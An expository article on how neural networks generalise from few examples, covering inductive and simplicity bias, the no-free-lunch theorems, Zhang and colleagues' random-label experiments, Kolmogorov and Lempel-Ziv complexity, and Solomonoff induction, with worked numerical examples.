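# Simplicity bias and generalisation from few examples in neural networks

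## What does a learner need besides its examples?

In machine learning, generalisation means predicting correctly on cases that were absent from training. Examples alone are not enough for this, because any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about the next case. A learner that generalises must therefore favour some rules over others for a reason the examples do not supply. One candidate is simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on functions that are simple under a stated measure of complexity. A prominent explanation of why neural networks work as well as they do is that they have this bias and that it mostly suits real-world problems.

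### Three examples, 288 quintillion rules

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the possible functions can be counted. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Most people guess 0, because f(x) = x fits everything seen so far. But sixteen inputs remain unseen, and each could have any of nineteen outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the three examples. Exactly one nineteenth of them give f(0) = 0, another nineteenth give f(0) = 1, and so on up to 18. One of the rivals is the cubic

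f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock does at 12. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic matches all three examples. At x = 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so the cubic predicts f(0) = 9.

The three input-output pairs are the training set, and each output is the label of its input. The target function is the true rule that produced the labels. A hypothesis is any function the learner might propose as the target, and it interpolates if it fits every training example exactly. Generalisation error is the share of wrong predictions on inputs outside the training set. Both f(x) = x and the cubic interpolate, but they agree only at the three training inputs, where the cubic's extra product is zero. If either one is the target, the other therefore has a generalisation error of 100%.

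Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the examples equally well. One of its two kinds, restriction bias, excludes some hypotheses outright. A learner that considers only straight lines, a₁x + a₀, has 19² = 361 candidates. Only one of them passes through the three points, and it predicts f(0) = 0. If the learner considers all cubics, it has 130,321 candidates. Nineteen of those fit the points, one for each possible value of f(0), so the examples no longer rule out any prediction.

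A small class of functions protects against lucky fits, but it can still be the wrong class, so the small number of lines doesn't fully explain why they work. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by constructing another class of 361 functions, all of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Again exactly one member fits the three points, but it is the cubic, which predicts 9. This class is rigged, because its first two terms are taken from the cubic itself. Still, if the cubic were the target, this would be the right class to choose and the lines would be the wrong one.

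A preference bias, by contrast, ranks hypotheses without excluding any. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with a polynomial that has many terms. The learner minimises its error on the data plus a penalty, the sum of γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. This penalises high powers of x more heavily but keeps them available. The learner therefore fits a straight line to points that lie on one, and uses the high powers when the points follow a complicated curve. Wilson fitted three curves of differing complexity with a second-order polynomial, a fifteenth-order polynomial, and a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised version did as well as or better than the other two at every training set size. The penalty still assumes something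 about the target, but the assumption is weaker than exclusion because extra examples can overcome a bad ranking but can't restore an excluded hypothesis.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

David Hume described this difficulty in 1739, and Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. To infer from past loaves of bread that the next loaf will nourish us, we must assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't prove this assumption by logic alone, because there is no contradiction in nature changing its course, and we can't support it from experience, because every argument from experience already relies on it. The no-free-lunch theorems express the same difficulty mathematically.

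Nelson Goodman sharpened it in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives a version in which a thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t has been green and therefore also grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two claims imply different colours for the first emerald examined after t. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" in a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green). Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it for many more predictions in the past. That describes the habit without showing that it is reliable. The cubic above is a numerical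 version of grue, since it matches the natural rule on every case observed so far.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian inference, a learner expresses its bias explicitly as a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The results are the posterior, the probabilities the learner gives the hypotheses after seeing the data.

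Suppose a learner considers three hypotheses about the 19 numbers: f(x) = x with prior 0.6, a step function (0 for inputs below ten, 10 from ten upwards) with prior 0.3, and the cubic with prior 0.1. The line and the cubic each give the three examples likelihood 1. The step function gives them likelihood 0, because its value at 4 is 0, not 4. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and dividing these by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.86, 0 and 0.14. The learner therefore assigns a probability of about 86% to f(0) = 0 and about 14% to f(0) = 9.

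The examples eliminated the step function, but the line and the cubic both fit them perfectly, so the odds between those two are still six to one. Among hypotheses that fit the examples perfectly, only the prior determines which is more probable.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner that tries to avoid bias by giving all 19^19 possible functions the same prior probability learns nothing about unseen inputs. After three examples, the posterior is uniform over the 19^16 functions that fit them, and each value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. Drawing from these functions at random until one passes a test on a few fresh inputs does not solve this problem, because the function that passes is still a random draw on every remaining input.

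### Networks, training and learning in context

A neural network is a function built from many units that each do the same small calculation. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, often replacing negative sums with zero. Units sit in layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, and the last produces a score for each possible label. The architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers there are, how many units each has and which units connect to which. Given an architecture, each setting of the weights determines one function, so the hypothesis class is the set of all functions these settings produce.

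The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and takes a small batch of training examples. For each weight, it calculates which direction of change would reduce the error on that batch and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with further batches, often passing through the whole training set many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to simplicity. If trained networks favour simple functions among those that fit the training data exactly, the bias is implicit in the sense used in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), meaning that nobody designed the algorithm to have it.

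Large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, can also learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given the text "4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, 11 gives 11, 0 gives" may well continue with 0. The same 19^16 functions fit the three examples whether they appear in the input or in a training set, so the model still needs an inductive bias, which must now come from its earlier training. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work arguing that the process resembles Bayesian inference, in which case the trained weights would encode something like a prior.

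### Networks that fit random labels

For decades, the standard explanation of generalisation was that the learner chooses from a limited class of hypotheses. A function that is wrong on half of all inputs has about a one in a million chance of fitting twenty random examples. If the class contains only 361 hypotheses, the chance that any function this bad fits all twenty is below one in 2,500. If the class is enormous, this argument no longer works, because some bad function will fit whatever the examples are. Theorists usually measure the size of a class by its capacity rather than by the number of hypotheses in it. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

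Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this explanation could apply to neural networks. They used CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held back for testing. They trained several networks by SGD on the true labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained the same architectures again with the same settings. The table gives the results without regularisers, which are optional additions to training meant to discourage overfitting.

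| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They did essentially the same on random labels, although those labels had no relation to the images, and their test accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels with no retuning. Networks also fitted CIFAR10 labels when the images were replaced with random noise. When only some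 of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

The classical explanation uses the capacity of a class of functions to limit the gap between training error and true error. For a given number of examples, the limit must hold for every function in the class, whatever the labels are. With random labels, the Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so any valid limit for that network and that number of examples must allow a gap of about 90 points. The same limit applies to the true labels, where the actual gap was about 14 points, and guarantees almost nothing there.

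Even if SGD reaches far fewer functions than the architecture can express, that limit does not explain why networks generalise. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of the reachable set the "effective capacity". The networks that fitted the random labels were trained with SGD, so the reachable set includes functions that fit the training data perfectly and predict at chance. Regularisers do not explain generalisation either. Switching on two common ones raised the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. They mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all of them lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the network still got 59.80% of test images right, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

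Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems give sufficient conditions for good generalisation, so the fact that these networks generalise without meeting them doesn't refute the theorems. Wilson reproduced the CIFAR10 pattern without a neural network, using a Gaussian process, a much older method that places a prior directly on functions. It fitted noisy labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably. He concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking, only a theory that considers which hypotheses a learner favours as well as how many it can express. That seems right, but it leaves open which hypotheses networks favour. The table suggests that architecture matters a lot, since three networks of similar size all fitted the true labels perfectly but differed by 33 points on new images.

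### The Occam view as an argument

The most common answer is a two-premise argument named after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

1. Among the functions that fit their training examples, neural networks prefer simple ones.
2. The target functions in the problems that people give to networks are mostly simple.

Therefore the function that a trained network computes will usually agree with the target on new inputs.

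The first premise is about networks, and researchers can test it without assuming anything about the world, by drawing random weights or training on chosen data and measuring the complexity of the resulting functions. The second premise is about the tasks. Sterkenburg and colleagues think its defenders have mostly not argued for it, and that the word "simplicity" has hidden this by making a substantive assumption sound like good method. They note that classical theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a class of functions to generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function.

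The two premises must also use the same measure of simplicity. The step function from the Bayesian example is simple to describe in words, but it is zero at ten inputs, so a polynomial needs a power of at least ten to match it. A learner biased towards low powers would learn it poorly. Wilson uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. With a different measure, the premises would be different claims.

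Each premise can fail while the other holds. The first fails for a learner with equal priors on all functions, which predicts f(0) at chance even when the target is as simple as f(x) = x. The second fails when the labels are random. The Inception network had the same training settings in both runs, so whatever bias it has was present in both, but it got 9.78% of the test images right when there was no simple rule behind the labels.

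## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems, most of which date from the 1990s, describe what a learner can achieve when nothing is known about the target except the examples. Roughly, a learner that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. Nobody disputes the mathematics, which is mostly counting, but people disagree about what it implies for the learners used in practice.

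### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for finite sets. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels. A function assigns one label to each input, so there are k^n functions. The learner observes the target's labels at m of the inputs. These observations fix a function's labels at those m inputs, but each of the other n−m inputs can still have any of the k labels, so k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations.

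If we also fix the label at one unseen input, k^(n−m−1) functions remain. This count is the same for every label, so the functions that fit the data divide equally among the k labels at every unseen input. The 19-number example was the case n = k = 19 and m = 3.

There are sixteen functions from four inputs (a, b, c and d) to two labels (0 and 1). If the learner observes f(a) = 0 and f(b) = 0, four of them fit the data, one for each way of labelling c and d. The table shows how three learners do on these two unseen inputs.

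| True labels of c and d | Error if the learner predicts 0, 0 | Error if it predicts 0, 1 | Error if it predicts 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The only other possible prediction, 1, 0, also averages 50%, and a learner that tosses a coin for each label has an expected score of 50% in every row. So every learner averages 50%, however it uses the two examples. A learner that extends the pattern (0, 0) and one that predicts a reversal (1, 1) get the same scores in a different order. The average is also 50% for any other labels at a and b, and therefore over all sixteen targets.

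### Wolpert's theorem and the textbook theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a more general result. Targets can be noisy, so that each input has a probability of each label, and some inputs can turn up more often than others. If we average uniformly over all targets, every learner has the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. With two labels, that error is 50%. This follows from the symmetry in the table, because for every target that gives a prediction a 30% chance of being wrong at an unseen input, another gives it a 70% chance.

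Wolpert's theorem applies to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. The user holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most. By the theorem, there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as targets on which it does worse.

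The result depends on how we score errors, and it holds when a prediction is simply right or wrong. If the penalty is the squared distance from the true label, a learner that always guesses 0.5 incurs 0.25 per input, while one that guesses 0 or 1 incurs 0.5 on average, so cautious guessing does better even under the uniform average.

A 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David contains a different theorem with the same name, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). For any learner and any training set size up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a target on which the learner's expected error is at least 25%, although another learner makes no errors on it.

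The counting argument gives a short proof. Suppose all inputs are equally likely. At least half of them are missing from the training set, and averaged over all targets, the learner gets half of those wrong. Its average error over all inputs is therefore at least a quarter, so its error must be at least a quarter on some target. The successful rival is a learner that ignores the data and always outputs this target. This rival has the answer built in, but it shows that a learner with the right bias could have learned the target.

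Wolpert concludes that all learners do equally well on average over targets. For each learner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fix a target it does badly on and average only over the random choice of training examples. They conclude that no learner succeeds on every target, which leaves open how common the bad targets are and whether some learners are better than others.

They also measure error on different inputs. The textbook theorem counts every input, including those in the training set, so a learner can get some right by memorising them. This is why the theorem's figure is 25% rather than 50%. The difference between the measures is tiny on a domain of realistic size. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider about a trillion equally likely inputs, each made of 40 yes-or-no features. With fewer than a million training examples, the two measures differ by less than about one in a million in expectation.

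Equality between learners therefore depends mainly on the average over targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which learners are not all equal. Belot studies learners that predict infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and he doesn't average over the sequences. Under several definitions of success, for every computable learner there is another learner that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others as well, so some learners are strictly better than others, though none is best.

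### Learning from earlier tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies even when a learner gets its bias from experience. An example is the seemingly reasonable choice to favour simple rules on the next problem because they worked on the last hundred.

Suppose there are N tasks, and the learner has seen the complete target for each of the first m. If we number the possible targets from 1 to k^n, the whole series of tasks becomes a single function that maps each task's position to its target's number. Guessing the next target means predicting this function at an unseen input, so the earlier proof applies with N in place of n and k^n in place of k. Among the series that match the targets seen so far, each possible target comes next equally often. For example, four inputs and two labels give sixteen possible targets. Even if the first ten tasks all had the target "always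 0", the eleventh has that target in only one in sixteen of the possible continuations.

Natural selection alone does not get round this, even though evolution produced capable learners from ancestors that presumably knew very little. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. An infinite population of creatures lives in the world of the 19 numbers, and each creature's genes fix one function. Each day brings one input x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, so all survivors handle those correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, a new input on day four leaves one in nineteen of the remaining creatures alive, the same share as on day one. Like a Bayesian update, selection has removed the creatures that failed without changing the proportions among those that passed.

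A small initial bias changes this. Suppose that 1% of the original creatures compute f(x) = x and the rest are a uniform mixture. Only one in 6,859 of the mixture survives three days, so nearly all the survivors compute f(x) = x, and about 98.7% of all the survivors live through day four. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started with a similar bias, because molecules can form simple computing machines, which would have made functions with simple circuits more common. If so, the original bias came from chemistry and selection amplified it.

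The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed another response, called meta-induction, which relies on whichever available methods have predicted best so far. This approach draws on guarantees like the one Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction*. On any sequence, a predictor that weights the members of a pool by their past success will have a total loss that exceeds any given member's by at most a fixed amount. But the guarantee is only relative to the pool, so if every member does badly, the predictor may too. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that meta-induction is a free lunch, which comes from correlations between the errors of different algorithms. He also objected that Schurz favours a particular prior, which Schurz (2023) denies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*.

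### Does the uniform average matter?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that Wolpert's theorem has little bearing on practice. The theorem averages uniformly over all possible functions, nearly all of which are patternless, whereas real datasets are highly structured, as their compressibility shows.

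The no-free-lunch theorems prove that all learners do equally well on average if all targets are equally likely. But treating all targets as equally likely assumes in advance that examples can't help any learner, so the result is unsurprising. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar criticism, drawing on a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he uses the uniform distribution over targets as a tool and does not claim that it describes the world. His central formula allows any distribution over targets. It gives a learner's expected performance as the sum, over all targets, of its performance on each target multiplied by that target's probability. A learner does well when it is "aligned" with the distribution, meaning that it succeeds on the likely targets.

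Non-uniform distributions over targets can favour opposite learners, as the four-input table shows. If the first row (0, 0) has a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, the learner that predicts 0, 0 has an expected error of 20% and the one that predicts 1, 1 has 80%. If the last row has the 70% instead, the two figures swap. Defending a bias towards simple functions therefore requires showing that the likely targets are simple, not just that some targets are likelier than others. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for this, so their case is an empirical one about the tasks people have met so far.

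Wolpert goes further and averages over all possible distributions, which makes every learner equal again. This step seems weaker. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to a similar move in his 1996 paper because a uniform average over distributions needs justifying as much as one over targets did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over all the problems a learner could face. They think Wolpert was wrong to demand that users of an algorithm prove that the true distribution favours it, when he had not justified his own uniform assumption.

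The theorems still support a more modest claim, which needs no distribution over targets. No learner that works from data alone performs well in every situation in which some other such learner does. Every such learner therefore has a bias that suits some situations and not others, and the data can't supply all of that bias. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point in response to people who dismiss the theorems as technicalities. Reasonable assumptions do remove the formal result, but those assumptions still have to come from somewhere other than the induction they support.

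### What the theorems leave standing

None of this makes all methods equally arbitrary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, takes a class of hypotheses and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training set. For a finite class F and m independently drawn examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most

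√(ln|F| / 2m),

whatever the target is. With 361 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, this is about 5.4 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors, ends up equally close to the worst hypothesis in the class. A user who has reason to trust the class therefore has reason to prefer the first method.

This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, under which the two methods are equal. When there are enough examples for the bound to be tight, the best and worst hypotheses in the class are both wrong about half the time under the uniform average, so it hardly matters which one a method finds. Wolpert also objects that such guarantees fix the target and average over training sets, while a real learner knows its training set and not the target. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about which targets are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald claim only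 a justification relative to the model. They accept that the choice of model needs its own defence, which leads back to Hume's problem.

Their argument is also hardest to apply to neural networks. As they acknowledge, the class of functions a large network can express is much too big to represent anyone's assumptions, and the training method strongly affects which of the perfectly fitting functions the network learns.

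The theorems don't show that each domain needs its own specialised algorithm, though people often infer this. They concern all possible targets, and the tasks that people care about may be similar enough for one bias to suit them all. Goldblum and colleagues note that the transformer, a single network architecture, has largely replaced both hand-designed image features and specialised models of language. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects that people often cite Wolpert for the claim that no single model can be best at everything, when his result is that learning requires assumptions. The textbook theorem is closer to that claim, but it covers all targets, including ones that nobody may ever meet.

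Even if different tasks need different algorithms, one procedure can choose between them. It can train c candidate algorithms on half of m examples and keep the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that its expected error is at most √(ln c / m) above that of the best candidate trained on the same half. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most about 2.6 percentage points. The procedure is also a learner, so the theorems apply to it too, and it will fail on any target that all 1,000 candidates fail to learn.

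## How can the simplicity of a hypothesis be measured?

Polynomial degree is too narrow a measure of simplicity, as the step function showed. Kolmogorov complexity is more general because any computer program can serve as a description. It is the length of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x:

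K(x) = min { |p| : program p outputs x },

where |p| is the length of p. The object has to be a string of bits, but we can write most hypotheses that way. Consider a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each setting of seven switches. There are 2^7 = 128 settings, so listing the answers in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits, and the complexity of the string serves as the complexity of the function.

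The table shows four such strings, each with a program in the language Python that prints it.

| 128-bit string | Program | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 128 zeros | `print('0'*128)` | 14 |
| 01 repeated 64 times | `print('01'*64)` | 14 |
| First 128 binary digits of √2 (10110101000001001111…) | `import math;print(f"{math.isqrt(2**255):b}")` | 44 |
| 128 coin flips | `print(f"{0x…:0128b}")`, with 32 hexadecimal digits in place of the dots | 52 |

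The digits of √2 look as irregular as the coin flips, but a short calculation produces them. At this length, the √2 program is only eight characters shorter than the one that spells out the coin flips, but the difference grows with the length of the string. To produce a million digits of √2, we replace 255 with 1999999 in the program, which adds four characters, while a million coin flips need 250,000 hexadecimal digits. The program for the alternating string also grows slowly. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the description "n repetitions of 01" grows only by about log₂(n) bits.

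The length of each program is an upper limit on K, because a shorter program may exist. A character takes eight bits, so the limits are 112, 112, 352 and 416 bits. The last two are larger than the 128 bits of the string itself, because Python words such as "print" take many bits. In a more compact language, a program could consist of a short instruction to copy what follows, and then the string.

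Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is a record of 128 coin flips and x is the same record backwards, K(x) is probably about 128 bits, but K(x|y) is only the few bits needed to encode the instruction "reverse the input". Extra input can't raise the complexity by more than a constant, because a program can ignore it.

### Most strings have no short program

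There are 2^n strings of n bits. A string that compresses by at least k bits has a program of at most n − k bits, and the number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of n-bit strings that compress by k bits or more is less than 2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−k). Fewer than one string in 512 compresses by ten bits or more, and fewer than one 128-bit string in nine quintillion compresses to half its length or less.

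The number of possible short programs is the same in every language, so changing the language can only change which strings have them. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the example of software that claims to shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. This claim must be false, because each file needs its own compressed version and there are fewer short files than long ones.

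Ard Louis, a theoretical physicist at the University of Oxford, applies this to learning. Most functions that fit a training set are also complex, so a learner that picked one without bias would almost never pick a simple one.

### Why no program can compute K

Suppose a program of 100,000 bits could compute K(x) for every string x. We could extend it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. The extra instructions would be short, and the number one million takes only 20 bits to write, so the whole program might have 101,000 bits. It would output a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. The argument is a version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words" seems to define that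 number in nine words.

Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that, in any formal theory whose theorems are true, no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n" about a string x can be proved once n is above some limit. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a higher complexity than that, but standard arithmetic can't prove this for any particular record.

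We can still approach K(x) from above. If we run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has output x so far, that length eventually falls to K(x). But we can't tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet output x.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Experiments need a measure that a computer can calculate, and a common choice is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Lempel and Ziv introduced in 1976. *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024) describes it as the rate at which new patterns emerge along a sequence. The procedure reads the string from left to right and cuts it into blocks. A block ends as soon as it differs from every stretch that began earlier in the string, and the complexity is the number of blocks. Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel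 Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, give this example:

010011101101100 → 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 101100

The first 0 and the first 1 are new, so each forms a block. The next 0 has occurred before, so the third block continues to 00, which has not. The fourth block likewise continues to 11. The fifth passes through 1 and 10, which have both occurred, and ends at 101. The last block is longer because its first five bits, 10110, also occur starting at the seventh bit of the string (the earlier copy may overlap the block). The block's sixth bit breaks the repetition, which gives six blocks in total.

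By this measure, 128 zeros have a complexity of 2, because everything after the first 0 repeats it. The alternating string has a complexity of 3. A string of n coin flips has a complexity of roughly n / log₂(n) when n is very large and somewhat more when n is small, so 128 flips usually have a complexity above 18.

A string can have a high Lempel-Ziv complexity even if a short program generates it. Estevez-Rams and colleagues compared random strings with the binary digits of √2, π and the golden ratio, all of which short programs can generate. Beyond about 1,000 digits, their Lempel-Ziv complexities were indistinguishable. The researchers also found a short procedure that builds strings with a higher Lempel-Ziv complexity than random strings of the same length, for almost all lengths they tried, up to a million bits. The procedure tries every pattern of one bit, then two bits, then three,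 and so on, and appends a pattern only if it would form a new block.

These errors are all overestimates of complexity. A long string with few blocks has a short description, because each block copies an earlier stretch and adds one new bit, so we only need to record where the copy starts, its length and the new bit. But a string with many blocks may have a short program that this method can't detect.

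### The output of random programs

Suppose we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The computer has to know where the program ends, so we use a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. This restriction adds at most O(log n) bits to the complexity of an n-bit string, and from here on K denotes complexity measured in such a language. The tosses produce a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L).

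Let m(x) be the total probability that a program chosen in this way outputs x. The coding theorem states that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

A random program outputs x with a probability m(x) of about 2^(−K(x)). The probability can't be much lower, because the shortest program for x already contributes 2^(−K(x)). It can't be much higher either, even if x has an enormous number of long programs whose probabilities add up, because Shen's proof shows that x would then have a short program too. We treat all possible descriptions as a line of length 1, on which a description of L bits takes up a segment of length 2^(−L). As we run more programs for longer, our lower bound on m(x) rises, and we reserve segments for x in proportion to it. The probabilities m(x) sum to at most 1, so there is room for every string if we shrink all the segments by a constant factor.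 This gives x a description of about −log₂ m(x) bits, and one fixed program can decode all such descriptions.

Every 128-bit string would be equally likely if we tossed the coin for the bits of the string, but when we toss it for the bits of the program, a string with K = 20 is about 2^110 times as likely as one with K = 130, up to a constant factor. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a similar upper bound on the probability of an output for many real-world processes that turn inputs into outputs, using a computable approximation in place of K. Researchers later looked for the same pattern in neural networks.

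### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to use random programs for prediction, and Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970. The task is to predict a sequence of bits one at a time by giving a probability to each possible next bit. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction in which every hypothesis is a program that makes such predictions, and a program of L bits has a prior weight of 2^(−L). The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x is

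ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where wᵢ is the weight of predictor i and νᵢ(x) is the product of the probabilities that it gives to the successive bits of x. After each new bit, we update the weights as in the earlier Bayesian example. The likelihood of a predictor is the probability that it gave to that bit.

The table shows a mixture of only three predictors, with programs of one, two and two bits, on the sequence 1, 0, 1.

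| | At the start | After 1 | After 1, 0 | After 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always 1" | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "alternate, starting with 1" | 1/4 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/9 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 | 7/8 | 9/14 | 9/10 | 1/18 |

We can score predictors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the bit that came next. A fully confident correct prediction has a loss of 0 bits, and a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit. The total over a sequence is also its prequential code length, the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using the predictor. On 1, 0, 1 the mixture gave the actual bits probabilities of 7/8, 5/14 and 9/10, so its total loss was 0.19 + 1.49 + 0.15 = 1.83 bits, while the alternating predictor's was 0.

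However long the sequence continues, the mixture's total loss will never exceed that of the alternating predictor by more than 2 bits, which is −log₂(1/4). Sterkenburg gives a short proof of the general bound. Log losses add up when probabilities multiply, so the total loss of a predictor on x is −log₂ of the probability it gives to x as a whole. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

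ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The left side is the total loss of the mixture, and the first term on the right is the total loss of predictor i. The mixture's extra loss over predictor i, called its regret, is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ. If wᵢ = 2^(−L), where L is the length of the predictor's program in bits, the regret is at most L bits.

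The proof makes no assumption about where the sequence comes from. It would also work with any positive weights, not only weights that are larger for short programs. For this reason Sterkenburg doubts that the bound supports Occam's razor. The mixture is reliable because it gives some weight to every predictor. But infinitely many predictors can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights must sum to at most one. Any such mixture has to favour some predictors, and the weights 2^(−L) favour those with short programs.

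### Few observations and many

Suppose the best predictor for some sequence has a program of 1,000 bits and makes no errors. A learner that always guesses fifty-fifty loses one bit per prediction, so under the bound, the mixture could do no better than guessing for the first 1,000 predictions. After a million predictions, the mixture's extra loss averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction.

The bound also limits the number of mistakes. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times on this sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a similar result, that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Such limits are finite for each sequence, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points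 out that they can be arbitrarily large.

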